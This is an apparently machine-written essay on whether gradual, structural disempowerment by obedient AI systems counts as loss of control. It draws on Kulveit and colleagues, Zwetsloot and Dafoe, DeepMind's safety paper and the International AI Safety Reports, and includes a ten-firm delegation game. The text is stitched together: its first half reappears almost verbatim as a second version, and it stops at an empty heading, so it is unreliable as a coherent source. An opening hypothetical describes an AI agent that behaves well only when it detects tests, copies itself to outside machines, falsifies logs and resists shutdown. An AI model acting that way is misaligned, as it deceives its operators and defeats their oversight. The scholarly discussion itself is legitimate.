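# Does structural disempowerment without a misaligned AI count as loss of control?

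## The question and the two kinds of scenario

In the literature on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Most writing on the subject concerns systems that work against the people who run them. Some researchers also use the term, or a similar one, for an outcome in which people lose their say over their economy, government and culture even though every AI system does what its owner wants. Others treat that outcome as a separate problem.

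Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of maintaining its servers, and training has left the agent with an unintended tendency to keep itself running. The agent behaves well whenever it detects a test, but at other times it copies itself to machines the company does not own and falsifies the logs that would reveal this. When the engineers find out, they try to shut it down and fail.

Now suppose that no system ever misbehaves. Banks hand lending decisions to AI systems because rival banks that did so lend faster and more cheaply. Ministries use them to draft rules and settle claims, and firms use them to hire and manage. Every system stops when its owner tells it to, but an owner who switched one off would lose business to competitors who kept theirs running, so hardly anyone does. After twenty years, the wishes of voters, workers and customers make little difference to how society changes.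 Nobody chose this outcome, and reversing it would require most owners to act at once.

The server agent is an example of active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The society of obedient systems is an example of structural disempowerment, a large and lasting loss of human influence over society. It results from many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any system pursuing goals contrary to human ones. In January 2025, Kulveit and co-authors described step by step how this might happen, and called it gradual disempowerment. The dispute is over whether structural disempowerment counts as loss of control.

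This is partly a dispute about words, but the definition affects forecasts and responsibilities. A forecast of a 10% chance of loss of control means something different if the term covers the bank scenario. An AI company that accepts responsibility for preventing loss of control can train and monitor its own models, but it has no obvious way to stop banks from competing.

### Aligned with whom?

Misalignment is the usual explanation of why a system might escape control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends to pursue, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Whether a system is misaligned therefore depends on which party is meant, and there are several candidates.

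The most important party for this question is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. The lending system's principal is the bank. The developer is a separate company that built the underlying model, and the borrower is neither principal nor developer. If the system turns down a borrower whom the bank would want turned down, it is aligned with its principal, whatever the borrower thinks of the decision.

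The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, deliberately leaves open whose intentions an AI must conflict with to count as misaligned. The January 2025 edition defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values, and adds that these could be the intentions of developers, operators, users, specific communities or society as a whole. If the standard is society as a whole, the obedient systems in the second example might all count as misaligned, since together they produce something that society would not endorse. "Disempowerment without a misaligned AI" would then be close to a contradiction in terms. The question is meaningful only if "misaligned" refers to the intentions of each system's own principal or developer.

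Alignment and control are also different. Uuk and colleagues argue that perfect alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because good enough safety measures might contain an unaligned system. They take the developer's point of view throughout, so loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This is reasonable for a single system, but it does not obviously carry over to a population of systems with different principals. Two law firms could each control a system that does exactly what the firm wants, and the court could still lose control of its docket because the two systems together file more than any judge has time to read.

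### Structural risk

AI policy researchers called harms of that sort structural well before the current argument. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the then prevailing habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, and proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how a technology shapes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their example was the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced states into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that few wanted. The trains in this account ran as intended, though historians still argue, as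 Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, about how much the railways mattered.

They also offered a test, which is to ask how much the risk would change if one agent behaved differently. Stopping the malicious user or making the engineer more careful would substantially reduce a misuse or accident risk, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. The risk from the banks is clearly structural by this test, because if one of them gives up AI lending, it shrinks and the others take its customers.

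Existing structures also influence how people build and use AI. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". This is competitive delegation, in which people hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so would otherwise win. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe were thinking mainly of war, markets and privacy. They did not claim that humanity might lose its influence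 altogether, and they did not use the term loss of control.

Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) brought the two ideas together. The paper, which Dafoe co-authored, sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. It divides the risks into four areas.

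| Risk area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A hostile system |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so | The complexity of the real world |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

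"Knowingly" here covers any case in which the reason for the harm is present in the system or its training, whether or not the system could put that reason into words.

Shah and colleagues do not treat loss of control as one of their four categories of risk. They sort risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, and explicitly not by domains such as loss of human control. The phrase therefore appears under two categories. Misalignment includes unintended, active loss of control, together with deception and scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a system hides from its overseers). Structural risks include the possibility that AI systems "may take over more and more political and economic responsibilities", which Shah and colleagues describe as threatening a gradual loss of control for humanity, citing Kulveit and co-authors.

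The stated purpose of the four areas is to group risks that call for similar remedies, so the division need not mean that misalignment and structural risk are different phenomena. Shah and colleagues also warn that the areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. On their account, misalignment is a property of the model, so in principle examining the model is enough to find it, while finding a structural risk requires looking at the setting in which people deploy the model. The paper leaves structural risks out of scope because they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. A finance ministry drawing up its own list might well put the boundary somewhere else.

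One part of Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risks fits competitive delegation poorly. They say these risks develop over long enough periods that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. But their background assumptions include the possibility that AI will automate research and set off a feedback loop, leaving very little calendar time to notice problems and react. If firms and ministries handed over their decisions during such a period, there might not be time to respond.

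### The International AI Safety Report in 2025

Bengio and colleagues were more willing to use one name for both outcomes. The January 2025 edition of their report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. It defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform many different tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A diagram then classes the loss of control as active if the systems actively undermine human control and passive if they do not. It further divides the active scenarios by whether someone designed or instructed the systems to behave that way.

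The passive kind can happen in two ways. People may delegate important decisions to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Or they may trust the systems so much that they stop checking them, if nobody requires them to. Bengio and colleagues draw on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations and discount evidence against them. They also note that a company or government may delegate more than it otherwise would to stay ahead of a rival.

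Passive loss of control is close to structural disempowerment, but the two only partly overlap. Passive loss of control is about oversight of AI systems, so it could involve badly misaligned systems that nobody is checking. Structural disempowerment excludes misaligned systems by definition. It could also occur under close oversight, for example if a bank supervised its lending system carefully for its own purposes while the public gradually lost all influence over credit. The 2025 edition therefore does not establish that structural disempowerment is loss of control.

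Bengio and colleagues gave the passive kind one paragraph and spent the rest of the section on the active kind, because it was more commonly discussed in the literature. They did not claim that the passive kind was less likely or that it counted any less as loss of control. They noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study" and that the field had no standardised terminology.

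Later usage supports the remark about terminology. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) lists the active and passive pair alongside a contrast between quick takeover and slow accumulation, and alongside "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its human controllers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting and achieving goals, which is so broad that loss of control scenarios "have existed for a long time". The active and passive pair has still spread. The House of Lords Library explained both kinds in a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, although the question before the House quoted a warning from the head of MI5 that describes only the active kind, about autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control".

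### The 2026 edition

The February 2026 edition keeps a general definition, under which loss of control scenarios are those where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The society of obedient systems fits this definition only partly. A bank that can halt its lending system tomorrow still controls it, but regaining collective direction over an economy that depends on thousands of such systems could be extremely costly.

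Bengio and colleagues do not pursue the point, because a footnote limits the section to active scenarios. The footnote describes passive scenarios as ones where broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it "for decision-making or other important societal functions". This is broader than the 2025 account, which was about failing to oversee particular decisions, and closer to structural disempowerment. The footnote refers readers to the section on human autonomy, where the report "partly" discusses similar scenarios.

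The report places loss of control alongside the reliability problems of AI systems, and places autonomy among systemic risks, after the labour market. It uses "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity for self-rule, and most of the evidence concerns individuals. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The section on autonomy also covers emotional dependence on chatbots and the quality of information. Competition appears mainly as pressure on organisations and governments to deploy AI quickly, before anyone has evaluated the effects.

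Bengio and colleagues discuss society-wide effects in a passage on gaps in the evidence. They report the argument that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, and the suggestion that individual losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects. This seems a fair judgement of the evidence, but the mechanism they describe starts with damage to individual minds, which structural disempowerment does not require. The bank's customers could keep all their critical faculties and still have no leverage over the bank.

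The loss of control section lists three factors that would have to be present. Systems must have sufficient capabilities to undermine human control, a harmful propensity (a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control), and a deployment environment that gives them the access and opportunity to do harm. Bengio and colleagues write that the propensity can arise because someone directs the system to undermine control or because the system is misaligned. Structural disempowerment gives systems ample access and opportunity, and the economic and strategic pressure that they cite as shaping deployment drives it. But the harmful propensity is missing, because no one tells the lending system to undermine anything and it has no tendency to do so.

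I do not think the three factors can be used to rule out structural disempowerment as a form of loss of control. They would rule it out if they were a test for loss of control in general, but the footnote limits the discussion to active scenarios, which involve a harmful propensity almost by definition.

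## The question and the two kinds of scenario

In the literature on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Most writing on the subject concerns systems that work against the people who run them. Some researchers also apply the term, or a similar one, to an outcome in which people lose their say over their economy, government and culture even though every AI system does what its owner wants. Others treat that outcome as a separate problem.

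Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of maintaining its servers, and training has given the agent an unintended tendency to protect its own continued operation. The agent behaves well whenever it detects a test. Otherwise, it copies itself to machines the company does not own and falsifies the logs that would reveal this. When the engineers find out and try to shut it down, they fail.

Now suppose that no system ever misbehaves. Banks hand lending decisions to AI systems because rival banks that already use them lend faster and more cheaply. Ministries use such systems to draft rules and settle claims, and firms use them to hire and manage. Every system stops when its owner tells it to, but few owners switch one off because they would lose business to competitors who kept theirs running. After twenty years, the wishes of voters, workers and customers have little influence on the society's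 direction. Nobody chose this outcome, and reversing it would require most of the owners to act at once.

The server agent is a case of active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves behave in ways that undermine human control. The society of obedient systems is a case of structural disempowerment, a large and lasting loss of human influence over society that results from many separate decisions to rely on AI, with no system pursuing contrary goals. In January 2025, Kulveit and co-authors described step by step how this might happen, under the name gradual disempowerment. The dispute is over whether structural disempowerment is a kind of loss of control.

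This dispute is partly about words, but people attach probabilities and duties to those words. If a forecaster puts the chance of loss of control at 10%, the meaning of that estimate depends on whether it includes the bank scenario. An AI company that accepts responsibility for preventing loss of control can train and monitor its own models, but it has no obvious way to stop banks from competing.

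### Aligned with whom?

Misalignment is the usual explanation of why a system might escape control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends to pursue. A misaligned system pursues unintended ones. Whether a system is misaligned therefore depends on which party is meant, and there are several candidates.

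The most important term here is "principal", the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. The lending system's principal is the bank, not the borrower or the developer, a separate company that built the underlying model. If the system rejects a borrower the bank would want rejected, it is aligned with its principal, however the borrower feels about it.

Writers on AI risk do not always define misalignment by the principal's intentions. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and commissioned by the countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defined it in its January 2025 edition as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. According to the report, these could be the intentions of developers, operators, users, specific communities or society as a whole. If the standard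 is society as a whole, the obedient systems in the second example might all count as misaligned, because together they produce something that society would not endorse. "Disempowerment without a misaligned AI" would then be close to a contradiction in terms. The question is meaningful only if "misaligned" refers to the intentions of each system's own principal or developer.

Alignment and control are also different. Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary: a perfectly aligned system remains controllable, and good enough safety measures might contain an unaligned one. They take the developer's point of view throughout, so loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This is reasonable for a single system, but it does not obviously carry over to a population of systems with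 different principals. For example, two law firms could each control a system that does exactly what the firm wants, yet the two systems together could file more documents than any judge has time to read, and the court would lose control of its docket.

### Structural risk

Harms of that sort were called structural in AI policy well before the current argument. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the then prevailing habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, and proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how a technology shapes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their example was the European railway network before the First World War.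 On one prominent reading, the trains ran as intended, but interlocking timetables forced states into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive moves and uncertainty. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

They also offered a test, which asks what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful would considerably reduce a misuse or accident risk, but a structural risk would stay roughly the same. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. The banks fit this description, because a bank that gave up AI lending would shrink as the others took its customers.

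Existing structures also influence how people build and use AI. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". That is competitive delegation, handing decisions to AI because rivals who do so would otherwise win. However, Zwetsloot and Dafoe were thinking mainly of war, markets and privacy. They did not claim that humanity might lose its influence altogether, and they did not use the term loss of control.

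Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, covered both ideas. It describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper divides the risks into four areas.

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver |
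|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A hostile system |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so | The complexity of the real world |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

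"Knowingly" here covers any case in which the reason for the harm is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, and expressly not by domains such as loss of human control. Loss of control is therefore not one of their four categories, but it appears under two of them. Misalignment includes unintended, active loss of control, together with deception and scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a system hides from its overseers). Structural risks include the possibility that AI systems "may take over more and more political and economic responsibilities", which Shah and colleagues, citing Kulveit and co-authors, say threatens a gradual loss of control for humanity.

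Shah and colleagues use the four areas to group risks that call for similar remedies, and warn that the areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The division therefore does not settle whether misalignment and structural risk are different phenomena. On their account, misalignment is a property of the model, so examining the model is in principle enough to find it, whereas finding a structural risk requires looking at the setting in which people deploy the model. They leave structural risks out of scope because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. A finance ministry drawing up its own list might put the boundary elsewhere.

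One part of their definition fits competitive delegation poorly. They say structural risks develop slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. But they also assume that AI might automate research and set off a feedback loop, leaving very little calendar time to notice problems and react. If firms and ministries handed over their decisions during such a period, there might not be enough time to respond.

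### The International AI Safety Report in 2025

Bengio and colleagues were more willing to use one name for both outcomes. The January 2025 edition defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. In a loss of control scenario, general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform many different tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A diagram classifies the loss of control as active if the systems actively undermine human control and passive if they do not. It then divides the active scenarios by whether someone designed or instructed the systems to behave that way or the behaviour was unintended.

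The passive kind can come about in two ways. People may delegate important decisions to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Or, if nobody requires them to check the systems' decisions, they may trust the systems so much that they stop checking. For the second way, Bengio and colleagues draw on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations and discount evidence against them. They also mention that a company or government may delegate more than it would otherwise choose to in order to stay ahead of a rival.

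Passive loss of control is close to structural disempowerment, but the two overlap only in part. Passive loss of control is about oversight of AI systems, so it could involve badly misaligned systems that nobody checks, which structural disempowerment excludes by definition. Structural disempowerment could also occur under close oversight, for example if a bank carefully supervised its lending system for its own purposes while the public gradually lost all influence over credit. The 2025 edition therefore does not establish that structural disempowerment is loss of control.

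Bengio and colleagues gave the passive kind one paragraph and spent the rest of the section on the active kind because it was more commonly discussed. They did not claim that the passive kind was less likely or less deserving of the name "loss of control". They noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study" and that the field had no standardised terminology.

Later usage supports the remark about terminology. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) lists several framings, including active and passive loss of control, quick takeover and slow accumulation, and "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its human controllers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting and achieving goals, which is so broad that loss of control scenarios "have existed for a long time". The distinction between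 active and passive loss of control has still spread. The House of Lords Library explained both kinds in a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, although the question before the House quoted a warning from the head of MI5 that describes only the active kind, about autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control".

### The 2026 edition

The February 2026 edition keeps a general definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The society of obedient systems partly fits this definition. A bank that can halt its lending system tomorrow has hardly lost control of it, but regaining collective direction over an economy that depends on thousands of such systems could be extremely costly.

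Bengio and colleagues do not pursue the point, because they limit the section to active scenarios in a footnote. There they describe passive scenarios as those where broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it "for decision-making or other important societal functions". This description is broader than the 2025 account, which was about failing to oversee particular decisions, and closer to structural disempowerment. They refer readers to the section on human autonomy, which they say "partly" discusses similar scenarios.

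"Partly" is accurate. The 2026 edition groups loss of control with the reliability problems of AI systems and places autonomy under systemic risks, after the labour market. Autonomy there means a person's capacity to govern themselves, and most of the evidence concerns individuals. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The section also covers emotional dependence on chatbots and the quality of information. The edition treats competition mainly as pressure on organisations and governments to deploy AI quickly, before anyone has evaluated the effects.

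Bengio and colleagues discuss society-wide effects in a passage on gaps in the evidence. They report the argument that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, and the suggestion that individual losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects. This seems a fair judgement of the evidence, but it concerns a mechanism that starts with damage to individual minds, which structural disempowerment does not require. The bank's customers could keep all their critical faculties and still have no leverage over the bank.

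The loss of control section lists three factors that would have to be present. Systems must be capable of undermining human control. They must have a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control. And people must deploy them in an environment that gives them the access and opportunity to do harm. Bengio and colleagues say the propensity can arise because someone directs the system to undermine control or because the system is misaligned. The deployment environment is clearly present in structural disempowerment, which is driven by the same economic and strategic pressures that they cite as shaping deployment. But the harmful propensity is missing, because no one directs the lending system to undermine control and it has no tendency to do so.

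The three factors cannot serve as a test for loss of control in general, because the footnote limits the discussion to active scenarios, and a harmful propensity is almost part of the definition of an active scenario. A reader who skips the footnote will treat the factors as a general test and conclude that structural disempowerment is not loss of control.

Some later research explicitly adopts this restriction. Uuk and colleagues repeat the 2025 distinction, then limit their study to unintentional active loss of control by power-seeking systems, because they reason that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They assessed 19 empirical studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the evidence without giving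 a probability. They list the omission of passive and delegated pathways as a limitation. Because all eight properties belong to AI systems, more studies of the same kind would not show whether competing banks can take control of a society away from its citizens.

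## How competitive delegation could remove human influence

Whether competing banks could do that depends on why banks, ministries and other institutions serve people at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions do so largely because they need people. People have explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott companies or choose one product over another. They also have implicit influence, because a government or company that depends on their labour, taxes and cooperation has to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing to take part, whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people underrate this implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

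The argument makes one large assumption, that AI systems will become cheaper or better than people at almost every task, including those that require judgement. Earlier machines took over narrow jobs, and people moved to work the machines could not do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well. They do not assume a sudden jump in capabilities or a system that seeks power. If people remained indispensable to some important part of the economy or the state, they would keep some of their implicit influence, and the argument would be weaker.

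They call an economy, a culture or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, so a misaligned economy is one that has stopped doing so. They write that this could happen while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". A misaligned economy therefore does not have to contain a misaligned AI system, although it is open to dispute whether all the systems in their account would really be aligned with their principals. They presented a later version at a 2025 machine learning conference as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The label is fair, because they support their argument with economic reasoning, historical comparison and a few examples, and do not measure the process itself.

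### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to show that the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. If firms replace workers with AI systems, households earn less from work. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, households then buy less, and firms have less reason to make what households want.

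Wages might rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a few years of rising wages would be poor evidence that the mechanism was not operating, which makes the account harder to test early on.

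Several pressures push firms towards delegation. A company that keeps strict human oversight makes decisions more slowly and pays more for them. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing it uses, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also obey minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their human workers, but AI systems bring few equivalent costs. Firms and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which speeds up the change and would leave fewer people with those skills if society later wanted to go back.

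Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how this might happen in a large office-based company. The company first hires fewer new graduates, since AI does entry-level work at a fraction of the cost and a hiring freeze attracts less attention than redundancies. As systems improve, it stops hiring juniors altogether, then uses a recession or a bad quarter to lay off the ones it has. Managers go next, until only the top executives remain. Some boards might eventually replace those too, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative step. They expect regulation, trade unions, sceptical managers and the importance of personal relationships in some industries to slow the process, but they think a firm that refuses to automate will lose to competitors that automate.

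### Ten firms

This example uses invented numbers to show how firms could reach an outcome that none of them wanted. Ten firms each choose between having people review their important decisions and delegating those decisions to an AI system. Delegating raises a firm's payoff by 3, but it also lowers every firm's payoff, including its own, by 0.5 because the firms lose some of their joint ability to decide where their industry is going. For example, they might no longer have enough people who understand the market to agree on common standards. If all ten keep human review, each gets a payoff of 0.

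| Other firms that delegate | Result for a firm that keeps human review | Result for a firm that delegates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 |
| Five | −2.5 | 0 |
| All nine | −4.5 | −2 |

Delegating always leaves a firm 2.5 better off than reviewing, because the firm collects the full 3 and bears only 0.5 of the cost of 5 that it imposes on the group. All ten therefore delegate. Although no system disobeys anyone, each firm earns 3, loses ten times 0.5 and ends at −2. Each would have had 0 if all had reviewed.

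A firm cannot fix this result alone. If it goes back to human review while the other nine continue to delegate, it gives up 3, saves 0.5 and falls from −2 to −4.5. A rule requiring human review at all ten firms would return each of them to 0. A voluntary agreement could help if enough firms joined. If seven kept human review, each of them would get −1.5 instead of −2, and the three outsiders would get 1.5 each. With only six members, each member would get −2, the same as without an agreement. Any of the seven would also gain 2.5 by leaving if the others stayed.

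The result depends on the numbers. With five firms instead of ten, universal delegation would leave each firm with 0.5, and there would be no problem for a rule to solve. The mechanism works only where the total loss a firm imposes on the group is larger than its private gain. Both amounts have to be measured, since they can't be worked out from the logic of competition.

The example also makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the firms bear all the harm from delegating, which gives them a reason to welcome the rule. In the bank scenario, much of the harm would fall on borrowers and voters. If all of it did, the ten firms would gain a total of 30 by delegating and would have good reason to lobby against any such rule. The second is that firms can return to human review at no cost. Suppose instead that the payoffs are totals over many years and that each firm has already dismissed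 its reviewers. If rehiring and training replacements cost a firm more than 2, it would be better off staying at −2 than returning to human review, even under a rule that bound everyone.

### The state

A rule binding all ten firms would normally have to come from a government, and governments also need people less when they can use AI. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because the states relied on them for taxes, work and military service. A state that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators need people too, at least to staff the police.

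AI could weaken this dependence in at least three ways. The state would collect more of its revenue from AI-run businesses and less from its citizens' earnings. Its police and army would need fewer people, leaving fewer who might refuse an order or side with protesters. Once AI systems drafted and interpreted its laws, they might become too complicated for citizens to understand or use without AI assistance. Kulveit and colleagues add that better surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it put any pressure on the state.

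Governments have their own reasons to delegate, since they fear falling behind rival states, want cheaper administration and may want more control over their staff. Human officials sometimes take bribes, build personal followings or object to a policy on principle, but an AI system that the government successfully controls does none of these things. In this part of the argument, the harm comes from the systems' obedience. A police force that always obeys the government is well aligned from the government's point of view, but it removes one of the few checks that citizens have on a bad government.

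The main historical evidence for the argument about taxation comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments tend to be less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, and Drago and Laine treat a richer and more unequal Norway as the best case for a society in which AI does the work. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that existing strong institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens. It does not show that they would survive the loss of several at once, because Norway still needed human workers, soldiers and civil servants.

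### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, habits, art and media, and treat ideas as competing to spread. Until now, ideas have needed human hosts. Ideas that helped people often spread because their hosts did well. Cruel or false beliefs could survive too, but an idea that did great damage to a community tended to disappear along with it. Once AI systems write, recommend and consume much of a society's culture, an idea could spread without helping people.

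Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. They report that a few lines of prompting produced similar behaviour in another company's model. They accept that Sydney did little harm. It is also weak evidence for a culture that no longer depends on people, since it was people who found Sydney interesting and spread the conversations.

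Competitive delegation explains less in culture than it does in business or government. People who confide in an AI companion usually do so because it is patient and always available, not because they need to beat a rival. The closest equivalent to competitive pressure is that it becomes hard to opt out when most news, entertainment and conversation pass through AI systems. Culture could also change faster than people can learn to cope with it, for example if AI systems tested thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory to find the most persuasive one.

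### How the losses reinforce each other

These parts of society can keep each other in check, as when states regulate markets and public opinion constrains states. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm from one part to another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to shape policy and opinion, and more money to do it with.

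They also argue that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, people would be fed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the government took charge of protecting people from manipulative AI-generated media, it would gain power over how citizens understand the world. More direct democracy would reduce that danger but leave policy more exposed to whatever had changed voters' opinions.

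By then, the government that could bind the ten firms might draw most of its revenue from them and rely on AI systems for advice about the rule. Voters who wanted the rule might get their news from systems that the firms run. A rule would still be possible, and governments did eventually restrict smoking. That societies might resist in time is a separate objection to the whole account. Kulveit and colleagues have shown that each check could weaken the others, but not that it usually would.

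### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a rich economy.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or state payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions | People cannot afford enough land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them |
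| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI systems mostly produce | People no longer understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them against their interests |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but voters and politicians have little effect on policy | The state pursues its own survival and treats citizens as a nuisance or a threat |

As an example of relative cultural loss, they cite Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce elaborate work and share it widely, yet their cultures have little influence within the states where they live.

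People could become richer and less influential at once. Suppose that they receive 60% of all income, and that their share then falls to 6% while the economy grows to twenty times its former size. Their total income has doubled, but 94% of all income now goes elsewhere and is spent on other things. This becomes absolute disempowerment when the recipients of that 94% want the same scarce things that people need. Computers could become almost free while land and electricity became unaffordable, so that a family with twice its old income could not pay to heat its home.

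Relative disempowerment would become absolute only if prices of necessities rose faster than human incomes and governments were unable or unwilling to reserve land and energy for people. It could in principle last indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as a disaster, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to ends of its own choosing. Relative disempowerment is also harder to classify as loss of control than absolute disempowerment, because people might be comfortable and elections might still take place.

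### Why it might be irreversible

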